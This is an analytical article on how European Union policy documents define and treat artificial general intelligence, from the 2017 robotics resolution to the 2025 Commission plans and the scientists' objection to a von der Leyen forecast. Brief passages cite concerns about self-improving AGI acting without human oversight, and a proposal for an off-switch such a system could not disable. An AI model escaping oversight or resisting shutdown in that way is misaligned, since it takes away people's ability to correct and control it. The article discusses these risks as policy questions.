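# How European policy treats artificial general intelligence

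## What do AGI and general-purpose AI mean in European policy?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans at most cognitive work. Researchers have no agreed test for it. Some think it may already exist, while others expect it decades from now. The European Union's main law on AI, the AI Act, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and covers the most capable AI through a different category, the "general-purpose AI model". The two terms mean different things, although a briefing for the European Parliament once treated general-purpose AI as a kind of AGI. The Act's category does not depend on views about AGI and includes many models that companies already sell.

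### General-purpose, frontier, superintelligent

Under Article 3(63) of the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping until a company puts them on the market. It does not compare a model's abilities with those of humans.

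The definition also contains nothing a developer could measure. The European Commission, the EU's executive, therefore supplied a rule of thumb in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model should normally count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations (FLOP) and it can either generate text or speech or turn text into images or video.

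One model in the annex to those guidelines shows how low this bar is. The Commission withholds its name and calls it Model C. It is a language model with 600 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A standard approximation multiplies the two figures together and then by six:

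6 × (0.6 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP

Model C exceeds the threshold, so the Commission would ordinarily treat it as general-purpose, but it is a small model. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, put the training compute of the most advanced models at roughly 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, about 80 to 800 times that of Model C. They also warn against confusing general-purpose AI with AGI, since a model can meet the legal definition of general-purpose AI without being capable of economically valuable labour, as is the case with Model C, which is nowhere near AGI.

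The Commission acknowledges that the compute threshold is crude. Its Model A has 3.8 billion parameters, six times as many as Model C, but falls below the threshold at 7.5 × 10²² FLOP because it was trained on far less text. The presumption can also fail in either direction. A model above the threshold stays outside the category if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model below it is included if it turns out to be broadly competent. A chess program trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would not qualify, even if it beat every human player, because its abilities would be too narrow.

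A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. The term is relative, so a model stops being a frontier model when enough better ones appear. It has no legal meaning in the AI Act. The Act's closest category is the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", which addresses the large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models.

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that would far exceed the best humans in nearly every field. Negele and colleagues find its definitions even sparser and vaguer than those of AGI, although developers such as Meta Superintelligence Labs and Safe Superintelligence Inc. now use the word in their names.

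### Three definitions of AGI, and what they do to the date

In its *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), a plan for AI infrastructure and investment, the European Commission describes AGI as "capable of tackling highly complex and diverse tasks, matching human capabilities", and expects the next generation of frontier models to bring a leap towards it. This description is clear enough, but it would be useless as a test because the Commission did not specify how many tasks the system must master, which humans it must match, or whether physical work counts. Two people could therefore honestly disagree about whether the same model was AGI.

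Negele and colleagues, writing for the research institute RAND Europe and a think tank called the Centre for Future Generations, define AGI more precisely, as systems that match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work. "Most" allows for some persistent failures, "economically useful" limits the standard to work that somebody would pay for, and "cognitive" excludes plumbing and nursing. But when they summarise their evidence on timing, they write "most economically valuable tasks" and drop the word "cognitive". That wording is close to the definition used by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which they read as arguably covering most physical labour. The rest of their report makes it fairly clear that they mean cognitive work, but anyone who quotes that sentence alone would be giving a more demanding definition of AGI.

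The stricter definition, which Negele and colleagues take from the *International AI Safety Report*, describes AGI as a system that equals or surpasses human performance on "all or almost all cognitive ...". The report is a review by experts nominated by 30 countries, the EU and other international bodies. Under this definition, a single persistent weakness can be enough to disqualify a system. For example, an AI that could draft contracts, write software and design experiments but could not pick up the unwritten know-how of an ordinary office might meet the RAND Europe definition but not this one.

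The time between the two thresholds depends on how evenly AI improves, and so far it has improved very unevenly. Negele and colleagues note that by 2025 AI models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while Anthropic's model Claude could not reliably run a small vending machine business. If progress remains this uneven, AI will reach the "most" threshold well before the "all" threshold. They sketch a possible order in which AI first takes over research on AI itself, then the desk-bound parts of science, then cognitive work in general, including work that relies on tacit knowledge, and finally physical work. Someone who identifies AGI with the start of that sequence could say it has arrived years before someone who identifies it with the end.

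Negele and colleagues estimate that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. This estimate uses the definition of AGI as a system that can do most economically useful cognitive work. The stricter definition requires a system to handle all or almost all cognitive tasks. Such a system could also do most of the paid ones, so it would arrive at the same time or later, though how much later is unknown. The *International AI Safety Report*, as Negele and colleagues summarise it, raises the possibility that AGI needs several fundamental changes of approach, which could take a long time. The Action Plan gives no date and refers only to "the next generation" of models and uses the word "towards".

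Differences in definition explain only part of the spread in AGI forecasts. Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, used a demanding definition that included general robotics, and in late 2024 they gave even odds of AGI by 2031. Their definition was harder to meet than the one in the RAND Europe report, yet their date was near the early end of the report's window. The two groups' differing views outweighed the difference in definition. An AGI forecast is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used, who made the forecast and when.

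### The Parliament's briefing of March 2023

*General-purpose artificial intelligence* (Madiega, 2023), a short note from the European Parliament's research service, introduced the subject to the Parliament's members while lawmakers were still arguing over whether the AI Act should cover general-purpose models at all. The Commission's original proposal had no specific provisions on them.

Madiega wrote that scientists generally divide AI technologies into two broad categories. "Artificial narrow intelligence" covers systems that perform specific tasks in a predefined setting, such as image or speech recognition. "Artificial general intelligence" covers machines built to handle many different intelligent tasks, reason abstractly and adapt to new situations. He then described general-purpose AI, such as ChatGPT, as "a new wave of AGI technologies".

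Madiega's classification of ChatGPT as AGI is understandable, since he used only two categories and ChatGPT plainly did not belong in the narrow one. But it means that AGI already existed by March 2023, and ChatGPT would not qualify under either of the two stricter definitions above. It qualifies under Madiega's because he requires AGI to be broad, but not as capable as a person.

The final law accidentally made the overlap worse. Madiega describes AGI as performing "a wide range of intelligent tasks", and Article 3(63) describes a general-purpose model as performing "a wide range of distinct tasks". A model like Model C falls under the Act's category without any claim about human-level ability. But someone who learned the vocabulary from the briefing and then read the Act could conclude that the EU had legislated for AGI. They might then dismiss the rules on general-purpose models if they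 think AGI is science fiction, or assume that the EU already has an AGI law if they think AGI is imminent.

### Who does what

The Commission proposes EU laws, and the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union adopt them. Voters elect the Parliament, while the Council brings together ministers from the member states' governments. (The European Council, where heads of state and government meet, is a separate institution, and the Council of Europe is a separate organisation outside the EU.) The Commission proposed the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, and the national parliaments received the draft. The Parliament's position is dated 16 June 2026 and the Council's decision 29 June, according to the footnotes to the published text, the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026). The regulation itself is dated 8 July.

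The Commission alone enforces the duties that the European Union's AI Act (2024) places on developers of general-purpose models, and its AI Office handles the practical supervision. Under Article 64 of the Act, the Commission also builds up the EU's expertise on AI through the office, and member states must facilitate the office's work. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house scientific service, advises the office but takes no enforcement decisions. It provides a pool of outside experts who advise on which models count as general-purpose and which carry systemic risk.

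Member states' ministers vote in the Council, and their representatives sit on the European Artificial Intelligence Board. The Commission presented a draft of its guidelines to the Board on 30 June 2025, less than three weeks before publication. However, national authorities cannot take over the Commission's job of enforcing the duties of general-purpose model developers.

### Which texts bind anyone

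Statements about AGI turn up in documents of very different weight. The table runs from the strongest kind to the weakest.

| Kind of text | Who issues it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Parliament and Council | Binds, with penalties where the law provides for them |
| Guidelines | Commission | Set out how the Commission reads and will enforce the law |
| Communication | Commission | Announces policy, spending plans or future proposals |
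| Parliamentary resolution | Parliament | Records a majority's political view and asks others to act |
| Speech | A single official | Signals intent or opinion |
| Commissioned study | Researchers working for an institution | Supplies evidence and advice |

Of these texts, only the AI Act is law, because it is a regulation. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* contrasts it with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that regulators elsewhere mostly preferred. The Commission's 2025 guidelines come second because of their practical effect. They do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, so a developer who ignores them is relying on winning in court. The Code of Practice of July 2025, a voluntary set of measures that developers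 can use to show they meet their duties, has a similar standing.

The other four kinds of text are legally equal, since none of them imposes a duty on a developer. Their order reflects what each issuer can do next. After a communication such as the Action Plan, the Commission can draft a law or launch a funding call. The Parliament can use a resolution to press for a law, but the formal proposal comes from the Commission. Such a resolution differs from the "position" that the Parliament adopts on a draft law, which is a step in making that law. A speech by the Commission President carries political weight because of who gives it, while a study's authority depends on its evidence.

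The RAND Europe report does not quite fit even the last row, because no EU institution commissioned it. The two organisations started the work themselves and paid for it from their own income and philanthropic gifts. The Parliament's research notes are also background reading for members, which makes the 2023 note's use of the term AGI less of a concern.

### National security

The EU's treaties, which rank above its regulations, leave national security largely to the member states. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, it "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Article 2(3) of the AI Act likewise leaves national powers over security unchanged, and it excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

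The word "exclusively" leaves the exception's scope unclear, since an army and an insurance company may well use the same system. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, a commentary on the legal website Verfassungsblog, argues that the exception contradicts earlier rulings of the Court of Justice, which has attached conditions to governments' national security claims. A future judgment could narrow the exception. The commentary also expresses doubt that anyone can cleanly separate national security from public security, where other EU laws may still apply.

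Under the EU's division of powers, the Commission can supervise the companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe, and it can fund computing infrastructure. But the 27 national governments would decide how to defend against a shift in the military balance between states, which Negele and colleagues think AGI could cause.

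## What have European policy documents said about AGI?

In 2017, the European Parliament raised the possibility of AI more intelligent than people in a text about robots, without using the term AGI. By 2025, the Commission was citing AGI as a reason to build larger data centres. In the years between, experts advising the Commission disagreed about whether AGI was realistic, and one consultant urged the EU to draft a global treaty on it.

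### What the Parliament cut from its robotics resolution

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution of 16 February 2017, deals mostly with who should pay when a robot causes damage. In one of the recitals, the opening clauses that give the reasons for a text, members noted the possibility that "in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity", but they attached no request to this statement.

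The first draft of the European Parliament's *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016) was much more alarming. Mady Delvaux, the member in charge of the file, wrote that AI could surpass humans "within the space of a few decades". She warned that if nobody prepared for this, humanity might lose the capacity to control its own creation and perhaps even "to ensure the survival of the species".

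Delvaux then proposed removing the date. Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's work, lists an amendment under her name in *Activities of Mady DELVAUX related to 2015/2103(INL)*. It replaces the reference to a few decades with "in a long-term perspective" and keeps the warning about survival. The Legal Affairs Committee cut the warning as well. The shorter sentence appears in the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), dated 27 January, and the full Parliament adopted it unchanged.

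The committee cut optimistic claims as well as warnings. Delvaux's draft had raised the prospect of "virtually unbounded prosperity" in the longer term and of robots one day becoming self-aware, but neither idea reached the final text. The committee seems to have disliked speculation of every kind.

Part of the concern remained in the paragraphs where the Parliament made requests. Delvaux had asked for research programmes with a "short-term verification of the outcomes". The European Parliament instead called for research into "possible long-term risks and opportunities". It also considered it essential that humans keep control over intelligent machines "at all times", but did not say how this could be guaranteed.

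The resolution had more force than most because the Parliament used its treaty right to ask the Commission for a law, and the Commission must give reasons if it declines. But the request covered legal questions "foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years", a period ending between 2027 and 2032. Members presumably expected AI that surpasses humans to come later than that. Negele and colleagues give a window for AGI that starts in 2030, so on some current forecasts the "long-term" possibility falls within the period the law was meant to cover.

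In the resolution's most futuristic request, the Parliament asked the Commission to explore making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", a legal status under which a robot would itself be responsible for paying for the damage it caused. Even this request had little to do with superhuman AI. The Parliament's official summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, covers the idea along with insurance, drones and jobs, but leaves out the recital on AI surpassing humans.

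### The expert group that could not agree

The next text came from the independent High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the Commission set up in June 2018 and asked for ethics guidelines and for recommendations on policy and investment. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group's work, recounts this in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The group's guidelines are voluntary and do not commit the Commission.

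The High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) on 18 December as a working document for consultation. The group stated on the cover page that the text did not prejudge its members' individual positions. The disclaimer mattered because the members had failed to agree on a chapter about critical concerns and asked the public for help with it.

A summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2019) lists the five concerns in that chapter: identifying people without their consent, AI systems that are not identified as AI, mass scoring of citizens, autonomous weapons, and "potential longer-term concerns". The examples of longer-term concerns were artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and "unsupervised recursively self-improving artificial general intelligence", meaning an AGI that keeps redesigning itself to be more capable without human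 oversight.

According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the draft drew more than 500 comments, and the group presented the final version on 8 April 2019. AGI now appeared in a footnote, where the group wrote that some people counted it among the long-term concerns, while many others thought it unrealistic.

The footnote reports a disagreement fairly, but it is of very little use to a regulator. It mentions that there were many sceptics without giving their reasons, and it includes no estimate of AGI's probability. Someone who thought AGI had a 5% chance of arriving within 20 years could honestly call it unrealistic and still want the EU to monitor its development, given what Delvaux had thought was at stake.

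The AI Act treats the draft's five concerns very differently. It bans social scoring, restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places, and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. It excludes military AI, and none of its provisions mentions AGI. The concerns that became rules involved existing practices or systems that companies could soon build, so lawmakers could describe them precisely enough to regulate. Nobody could have described self-improving AGI that precisely in 2019, however likely they thought it was.

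The Parliament returned to AI as a whole in May 2022, with a long resolution on AI in a digital age prepared by a special committee. Members worried mainly that the EU had fallen behind in the global race for technological leadership, a concern that reappears in the Commission's 2025 plans.

### A treaty proposal in February 2023

While planning the second phase of Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme, the European Commission received a set of short foresight papers. One of them, *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities* (Glenn, 2023), was entirely about AGI. Jerome Glenn, who leads the futures think tank The Millennium Project, argued that governments had spent years on principles for existing narrow AI and had given little attention to what might follow. His paper is outside advice with no legal weight, but it is far more detailed about AGI than anything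 the Commission has published in its own name.

Glenn defined AGI as AI that has a human-like capacity to solve new problems but whose goals humans still set. He used "superintelligence" for AI that sets its own goals in ways humans neither notice nor understand. He put ChatGPT in a grey area between narrow and general systems, and wrote that AGI "should not be confused" with general-purpose AI. The Commission therefore had this last distinction available a month before Madiega's briefing for members of the Parliament blurred it.

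Glenn's main argument was that work on an AGI treaty should start at once. Negotiating and ratifying the treaty, and then building a body to enforce it, might take ten, twenty or more years, and some experts thought AGI possible within ten to twenty. Glenn also thought that the "initial conditions" built into the first AGI would largely determine whether a later superintelligence was good for humanity, and he doubted that anyone could correct them afterwards.

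He listed some of the conditions he had in mind:

- an off-switch that the AGI cannot disable
- a log of changes to its neural network, similar to a flight recorder
- human supervision whenever the system copies itself
- auditing that runs continuously, because a system that rewrites its own code could make an annual audit worthless within days

If the EU had begun in 2023 and the work had taken ten to twenty years, the treaty would have come into operation between 2033 and 2043. The experts Glenn cited thought AGI possible in that same period, so the treaty might have come too late even if the EU had started immediately. He also cited experts who expected AGI before 2030. If they were right, it was already too late for the treaty to be ready in time.

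The same problem weakens Glenn's answer to people who fear that early rules would stifle research. He said that rules would take at least ten years to arrive, so they could not block early development. This is probably true, but rules that arrive so late could not make early development safer either.

Glenn wrote that a governance system would have to keep pace with AGI, be enforceable everywhere and exist before AGI does. He wrote that "taken together, it seems impossible", but pointed out that people had once thought the same about landing on the moon. He went through seven possible models, including a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and found a serious flaw in each. Of these, he thought a decentralised institution of a kind that does not yet exist might work best.

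Glenn's evidence for a race towards AGI is weaker. He cited President Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and a 2017 Chinese plan to lead the field by 2030. He acknowledged that the Chinese plan does not use the term AGI. He reasoned that both statements must have referred to AGI because narrow AI already existed, but a government can want to dominate a technology that already exists. Companies such as DeepMind, which were openly trying to build AGI, would have been better evidence.

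Glenn ended with nine recommendations, including that the EU draft its own treaty text, fund research on auditing AGI, talk to Interpol about enforcement and train Commission staff for the transition. The Commission's AI strategy of October 2025 lists the G7, the G20, the OECD, the Council of Europe and the United Nations as forums for cooperation on AI but does not propose an agreement on AGI.

### The warning of September 2023

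In her State of the Union address to the Parliament on 13 September 2023, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen quoted a one-sentence statement that hundreds of researchers and company leaders had signed that spring. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

Neither the statement nor the speech mentions AGI. A person could sign the statement out of fear of a superintelligence, or of terrorists using a much less capable model to design a virus. Von der Leyen did not say which danger she meant. But as Commission President, she told the Parliament that leading experts took the risk of human extinction from AI seriously, six years after a parliamentary committee had deleted a milder warning.

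In the speech, von der Leyen also suggested an international panel of scientists on AI, modelled on the one for climate change, and promised to open the EU's supercomputers to AI start-ups. The Commission followed up on this promise with its "AI Factories", public supercomputing centres that also offer data and support services. By March 2025 the EU had selected 13 of them.

### The AI Continent Action Plan

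In April 2025 the Commission proposed facilities several times larger, and this time it mentioned AGI in its argument. AGI appears twice in the Action Plan's section on "AI Gigafactories", once to argue for more computing power and once to argue for more private money.

The European Commission observes that in two years models have moved from processing text to reasoning, handling several kinds of media and acting as agents. It expects this trend to continue and the next generation to "unlock a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence". The best AI Factories have up to 25,000 advanced processors, but the Commission says that leading in the next generation would take far more, so each gigafactory would have over 100,000.

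In the second passage, the Commission writes that advancing the frontier, "including towards" AGI, also requires European companies to grow. It proposes bringing in investment funds and using public procurement, worth more than 15% of the EU's GDP, as a market for innovative products. It also restates its plan to favour European suppliers in critical technologies. Neither passage mentions any danger from AGI.

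The Commission wants to mobilise €20 billion through a new investment facility for up to five gigafactories. In its example, the EU and member states would contribute grants and private partners would finance the rest.

How much closer to AGI would this bring Europe? The Commission does not estimate how much training a gigafactory could do, but a rough figure is easy to work out. Suppose each processor has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, achieves 40% of that in practice, and spends 100 days (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) on a single model:

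25,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

On these assumptions, the largest AI Factory could already train a model using between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, the range Negele and colleagues gave for the most advanced models in 2025. But training would take the whole machine for three months, and the EU built the factories for start-ups, universities and public bodies to share. A gigafactory could exceed that range. So the Commission is right that Europe needs something bigger to compete at the frontier, but four times as much computing power does not by itself make AGI likely.

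Another figure in the plan is harder to defend. The Commission says that gigafactories will train models with "hundreds of trillions of parameters". Take the bottom of that range, 100 trillion, and train the model on the 36 trillion tokens that the Commission's own Model C used. The standard approximation gives:

6 × 10¹⁴ × (3.6 × 10¹³) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP

This is more than 60 times what the gigafactory above could do in 100 days, so the job would take it about 17 years. Some models use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token, which reduces the computation needed in proportion, and a gigafactory could have more or faster processors than assumed here. But the figure works only for a very particular kind of model, and the Commission does not mention this condition. The sentence on AGI comes just before the figure in the same section and deserves the same caution.

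The schedule is also a problem. The Commission planned to open the official call for gigafactories at the end of 2025, but it notes in the same plan that permits for a data centre in Europe often take more than 48 months. At that pace, a project that started without permits would get them at the end of 2029, and developers release new generations of models far more often than every four years. If the next generation did bring the leap, the gigafactories would be too late for it. The Commission intended to speed up permits with a separate law, and a consortium could choose a site that already has them, so the delay might be much shorter.

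Most of the case for gigafactories doesn't depend on AGI. The Commission also argues that Europe relies on foreign cloud providers, that the pandemic showed the danger of fragile supply chains, and that companies need computing power to compete. AGI adds urgency, because a region that falls behind on it might not be able to catch up, as regions often can with ordinary technologies. That would be a strong argument for gigafactories if there were evidence that AGI was close and that a lack of processors was holding it back, but the Commission gives none and cites no source for the expected leap.

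### The Apply AI Strategy

The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy*, a communication of 8 October 2025, is mainly about getting ordinary businesses to use AI, because only 13.5% of them were using it. It mentions AGI in a section on AI as a "production factor", an economist's term for an input such as labour or capital. The Commission writes that advances in memory, reasoning and autonomous behaviour are "paving the way towards" AGI, which it defines as AI "capable of performing any cognitive task that humans can".

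This definition is stricter than the one the Commission had used six months earlier. In April AGI had to handle "highly complex and diverse tasks" at a human level, but by October it had to handle any cognitive task. The Commission also weakened its prediction. It had expected a leap from the next generation of models, but now described a path without saying how long it would be. Both changes make the claim safer, because a stricter definition puts AGI further off and a prediction without a date is hard to prove wrong. The Commission does not say whether it had changed its mind or different officials had written the two texts.

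It again called for investment. A "Frontier AI Initiative" would bring together Europe's leading companies and laboratories, and EU-wide competitions would give teams free time on public supercomputers to build advanced models. The results would be open and widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses. This openness suits a policy of reducing dependence on American suppliers, but would suit a policy on dangerous AGI much less well, because nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it for anyone to download.

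The strategy does address safety. The Commission wants frontier AI with "safety and security as integral features", and it points to the AI Office's supervision under the AI Act. The pages on defence also mention an expectation that frontier models could deliver "strategic and military superiority". But the strategy does not connect any of this to AGI, and it does not mention that von der Leyen had quoted a warning about extinction.

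The Commission does cite scientific support for its more modest opening statement that AI is advancing at an unprecedented pace. The source is an outlook on generative AI that its own Joint Research Centre published in June 2025, which the Commission also cites on how exposed teachers are to the technology. It cites no source for what either of the year's communications says about AGI. Von der Leyen made a bolder claim in a budget speech in May 2025, when she said that AI would approach human reasoning the following year.

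### From warning to investment

The table sets these texts beside the AI Act.

| Date | Document | Weight | What it says of AGI | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | European Parliament, robotics resolution | Non-binding request for a law | AI could surpass human intellect in the long term; does not use the term AGI | The request for a law concerned robots and liability |
| December 2018 | High-Level Expert Group on AI, draft guidelines | Working document | Self-improving AGI is a possible longer-term concern; members disagree | Public consultation |
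| April 2019 | Expert group, final guidelines | Voluntary guidance | Some see a long-term concern, many think it unrealistic | Other concerns from the draft became rules in the AI Act |
| February 2023 | Glenn, foresight paper | Outside advice | The EU should draft a treaty on AGI | The Commission proposed no such treaty in its October 2025 strategy |
| September 2023 | State of the Union address | Speech | Quotes a warning of extinction from AI; does not mention AGI | Supercomputer access for start-ups |
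| June 2024 | AI Act | Binding law | Does not mention AGI | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| April 2025 | European Commission, Action Plan | Communication | The next models should bring a leap towards AGI | Call for interest in gigafactories, opened the same day |
| October 2025 | European Commission, Apply AI Strategy | Communication | Current advances are paving the way towards AGI | Frontier AI Initiative announced |

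Those who raised the prospect of superhuman or extremely dangerous AI in 2016 and 2023 were warning about it. In 2025 the Commission presented AGI as something Europe should help to build. None of these texts explicitly calls AGI a distraction, although the expert group's footnote comes close.

Much of the change in tone comes from the type of document. An industrial plan exists to justify spending, so it naturally presents a powerful technology as an opportunity. Commission officials were still discussing large-scale dangers in 2025, as they prepared to supervise the most advanced models under the AI Act. They did so in other documents, which used the term "systemic risk".

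This separation makes it hard to tell what the Commission believes. If it expected the next generation of models to bring a leap towards AGI, this should matter at least as much to the officials who supervise those models as to the ones who buy processors for them. If the sentence was mostly meant to strengthen a funding proposal, nobody should quote it as an official forecast. The second reading seems more likely, given the missing sources and the softer wording six months later.

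The AI Act does not contain the term AGI, so a company's legal duties do not change if it announces or denies that it has built such a system.

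## Why was the Commission President asked to withdraw her claim about human reasoning?

In May 2025, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that AI would probably approach human reasoning the following year. In November, 73 scientists asked her to withdraw the claim, which they called unscientific. The Commission replied that it was not predicting human-level AI for the next year. It does not appear to have withdrawn the statement, and neither side has said how to check it.

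### One example in a budget speech

The EU fixes its budget for seven years at a time, and the current one runs from 2021 to 2027. *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (von der Leyen, 2025), delivered on 20 May, argued that this budget was too rigid. It dated from 2019 and 2020, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. 90% of the money was committed in advance, and flexible instruments made up less than 4%.

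The Commission President used AI and natural disasters as examples of things that nobody can plan for years ahead. During the negotiations on the current budget, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but now "we expect this to happen already next year". She immediately added that nobody could tell where innovation would lead by 2034, when the next budget ends. She did not mention AGI. She did not ask for AI funding at that point either, but she later listed AI among the sectors that a new European Competitiveness Fund would support.

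Her argument doesn't depend on the forecast being right. If expectations about AI can shift by 24 years within five or six years, governments should avoid committing nearly all their money in advance. But such a large shift is also a reason to distrust the new date.

The earlier date of 2050 is also doubtful. Von der Leyen did not say who had expected it. The expert group that advised the Commission in 2019 gave no date for AGI and recorded only that its members disagreed about whether it was realistic. She may have meant another forecast, but there was no settled view in Brussels for the new forecast to replace.

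### What the Commission disclosed

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, wanted to know where the claim came from, so it used the public's right under EU law to request documents from the institutions. The Commission took about three months to answer.

*La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), an article from the Italian news site L'Indipendente, gives the fullest account of the Commission's answer. The Commission cited its staff's "professional knowledge" and the scientific literature, and named four people. Three of them run companies that profit from high expectations of AI: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes the processors that AI developers buy. The fourth was Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal and a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's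 highest honour. Combs's *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* reports that the Commission also supplied quotations.

In their later letter, the scientists named only the three executives. Leaving out Bengio made the Commission look more dependent on companies than its answer suggested. But including him does little to support the forecast, because the 2026 date still needs a method behind it, however respected he is.

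### The scientists' letter

The ICCL published the open letter on 10 November 2025. It had 73 signatories from Europe, the UK and North America, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). Their fields included computer science, cognitive science, psychology and sociology, according to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*. L'Indipendente counted more than 200 signatories by 14 November. Three days later, *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, by Shrishak and Birhane (2025), who both signed the letter, gave the same figure.

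The signatories asked von der Leyen to retract the statement, carefully examine other marketing claims about AI, and seek impartial scientific advice.

A Czech blog post, *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), reproduces much of the text. The signatories called the executives' forecasts "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". In their view, a Commission President who repeats such statements without independent checks damages Europe's reputation as a trustworthy source of scientific knowledge. They also thought she was feeding a speculative bubble.

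They also had a more practical worry, quoted in L'Indipendente, that the statement would make it harder for Commission staff to judge AI companies' claims about their products just as those staff were preparing to regulate the companies. The AI Office supervises the general-purpose models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell in Europe, and its officials may hesitate to challenge a company's account of its model if the President has already accepted the company's view of the future. The statement could also have the opposite effect, because an official who believes these models are close to human reasoning has more reason to inspect them thoroughly.

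### The Commission's reply

A Commission spokesperson replied through the press, as the Irish public broadcaster RTÉ reported in *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. The spokesperson said the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the next year, that progress was "moving faster than older forecasts suggested", and that responsible planning meant preparing for different scenarios.

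Von der Leyen used the word "approach", which does not mean "reach", but several people missed the difference. MLex summarised the claim as AI reaching human-level reasoning. The Lifeboat Foundation's headline, *President of European Commission expects human-level AI by 2026*, went further by leaving out reasoning. Reasoning is only part of what people do, so an AI could reason well and still fall short of human-level AI in general. Combs wrote of a statement about superintelligence, which von der Leyen had not mentioned.

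But the word "approach" is not a sufficient defence of the claim. If it meant only that AI was getting closer to human reasoning, that was already happening in 2019, and nobody would have expected to wait until 2050 for it. Von der Leyen's contrast between the two dates makes sense only if she meant a particular level of reasoning, close to that of humans. She therefore did forecast that AI would reach near-human reasoning in a particular year.

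The point about older forecasts is accurate but incomplete. The Commission President did say that progress had beaten earlier expectations, but she also named a new date, which she didn't need to do to make that claim.

The point about scenarios fits the rest of von der Leyen's speech, where she stressed how little anyone can know about the future, but her sentence about AI contains only one scenario. She could have said that AI might approach human reasoning within a few years or might take decades, and that the budget had to cope with either. This would have supported her case for flexibility just as well and given the scientists much less to object to. The spokesperson presented a more careful version of the claim as what she had meant all along.

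The Commission had already become more careful in its written documents. Its Apply AI Strategy, published a month before the letter, gave no date for AGI. There is no public sign that the Commission ever retracted the sentence in the speech.

### The ChatGPT link

The Commission's answer about its sources caused a second dispute because at least one link in it showed signs of coming from ChatGPT. On 14 November the ICCL announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. Kris Shrishak, a senior fellow at the ICCL and a signatory of the letter, said that public bodies should disclose any use of generative AI in public documents, even when staff have checked the output. The ICCL also suspected that the Commission had broken its own guidelines, which, according to L'Indipendente, tell staff not to put AI-generated content in official communications.

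A spokesperson said the Commission had its own GPT tool, staff used AI in their daily work, and "there is always human oversight", according to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*. Shrishak and Birhane put the cost of the in-house tool, GPT@EC, at about €7 million over three years. But that tool does not obviously explain a link from ChatGPT, which is OpenAI's public service.

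The link does not prove that ChatGPT wrote any of the answer. An official could have asked it for sources, copied an address and written the answer personally. But that would still suggest that someone looked for support only after the ICCL had asked for it. The four names might then be the best backing officials could find in the summer of 2025, and the speechwriters might have relied on something else, or on nothing. The scientists' charge that von der Leyen relied on three executives depends on the Commission's list being a true record of where the sentence came from. If it was not, the charge is partly wrong, but the Commission looks worse, because it would have made the forecast first and sought the evidence later.

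In *Ombudsman makes suggestions to help ensure accountability in Commission’s use of AI*, the European Ombudsman had already suggested that the Commission consider telling people when AI had helped to prepare a reply to them. Because this was a suggestion, ignoring it would not by itself break a rule.

No decision on the ICCL's complaint appears to be public. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho mentioned three open inquiries into AI in the EU administration when she presented her annual report in 2026. They concerned the development of AI standards, the use of AI by experts who assess funding bids, and possible gaps between the AI Act and a related Code of Practice, and none was about the ChatGPT link. The office may have closed the complaint or never opened an inquiry into it. That would not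 be unusual, since the office received nearly 3,500 complaints in 2025 and opened 492 inquiries.

### Was the claim false, or only badly supported?

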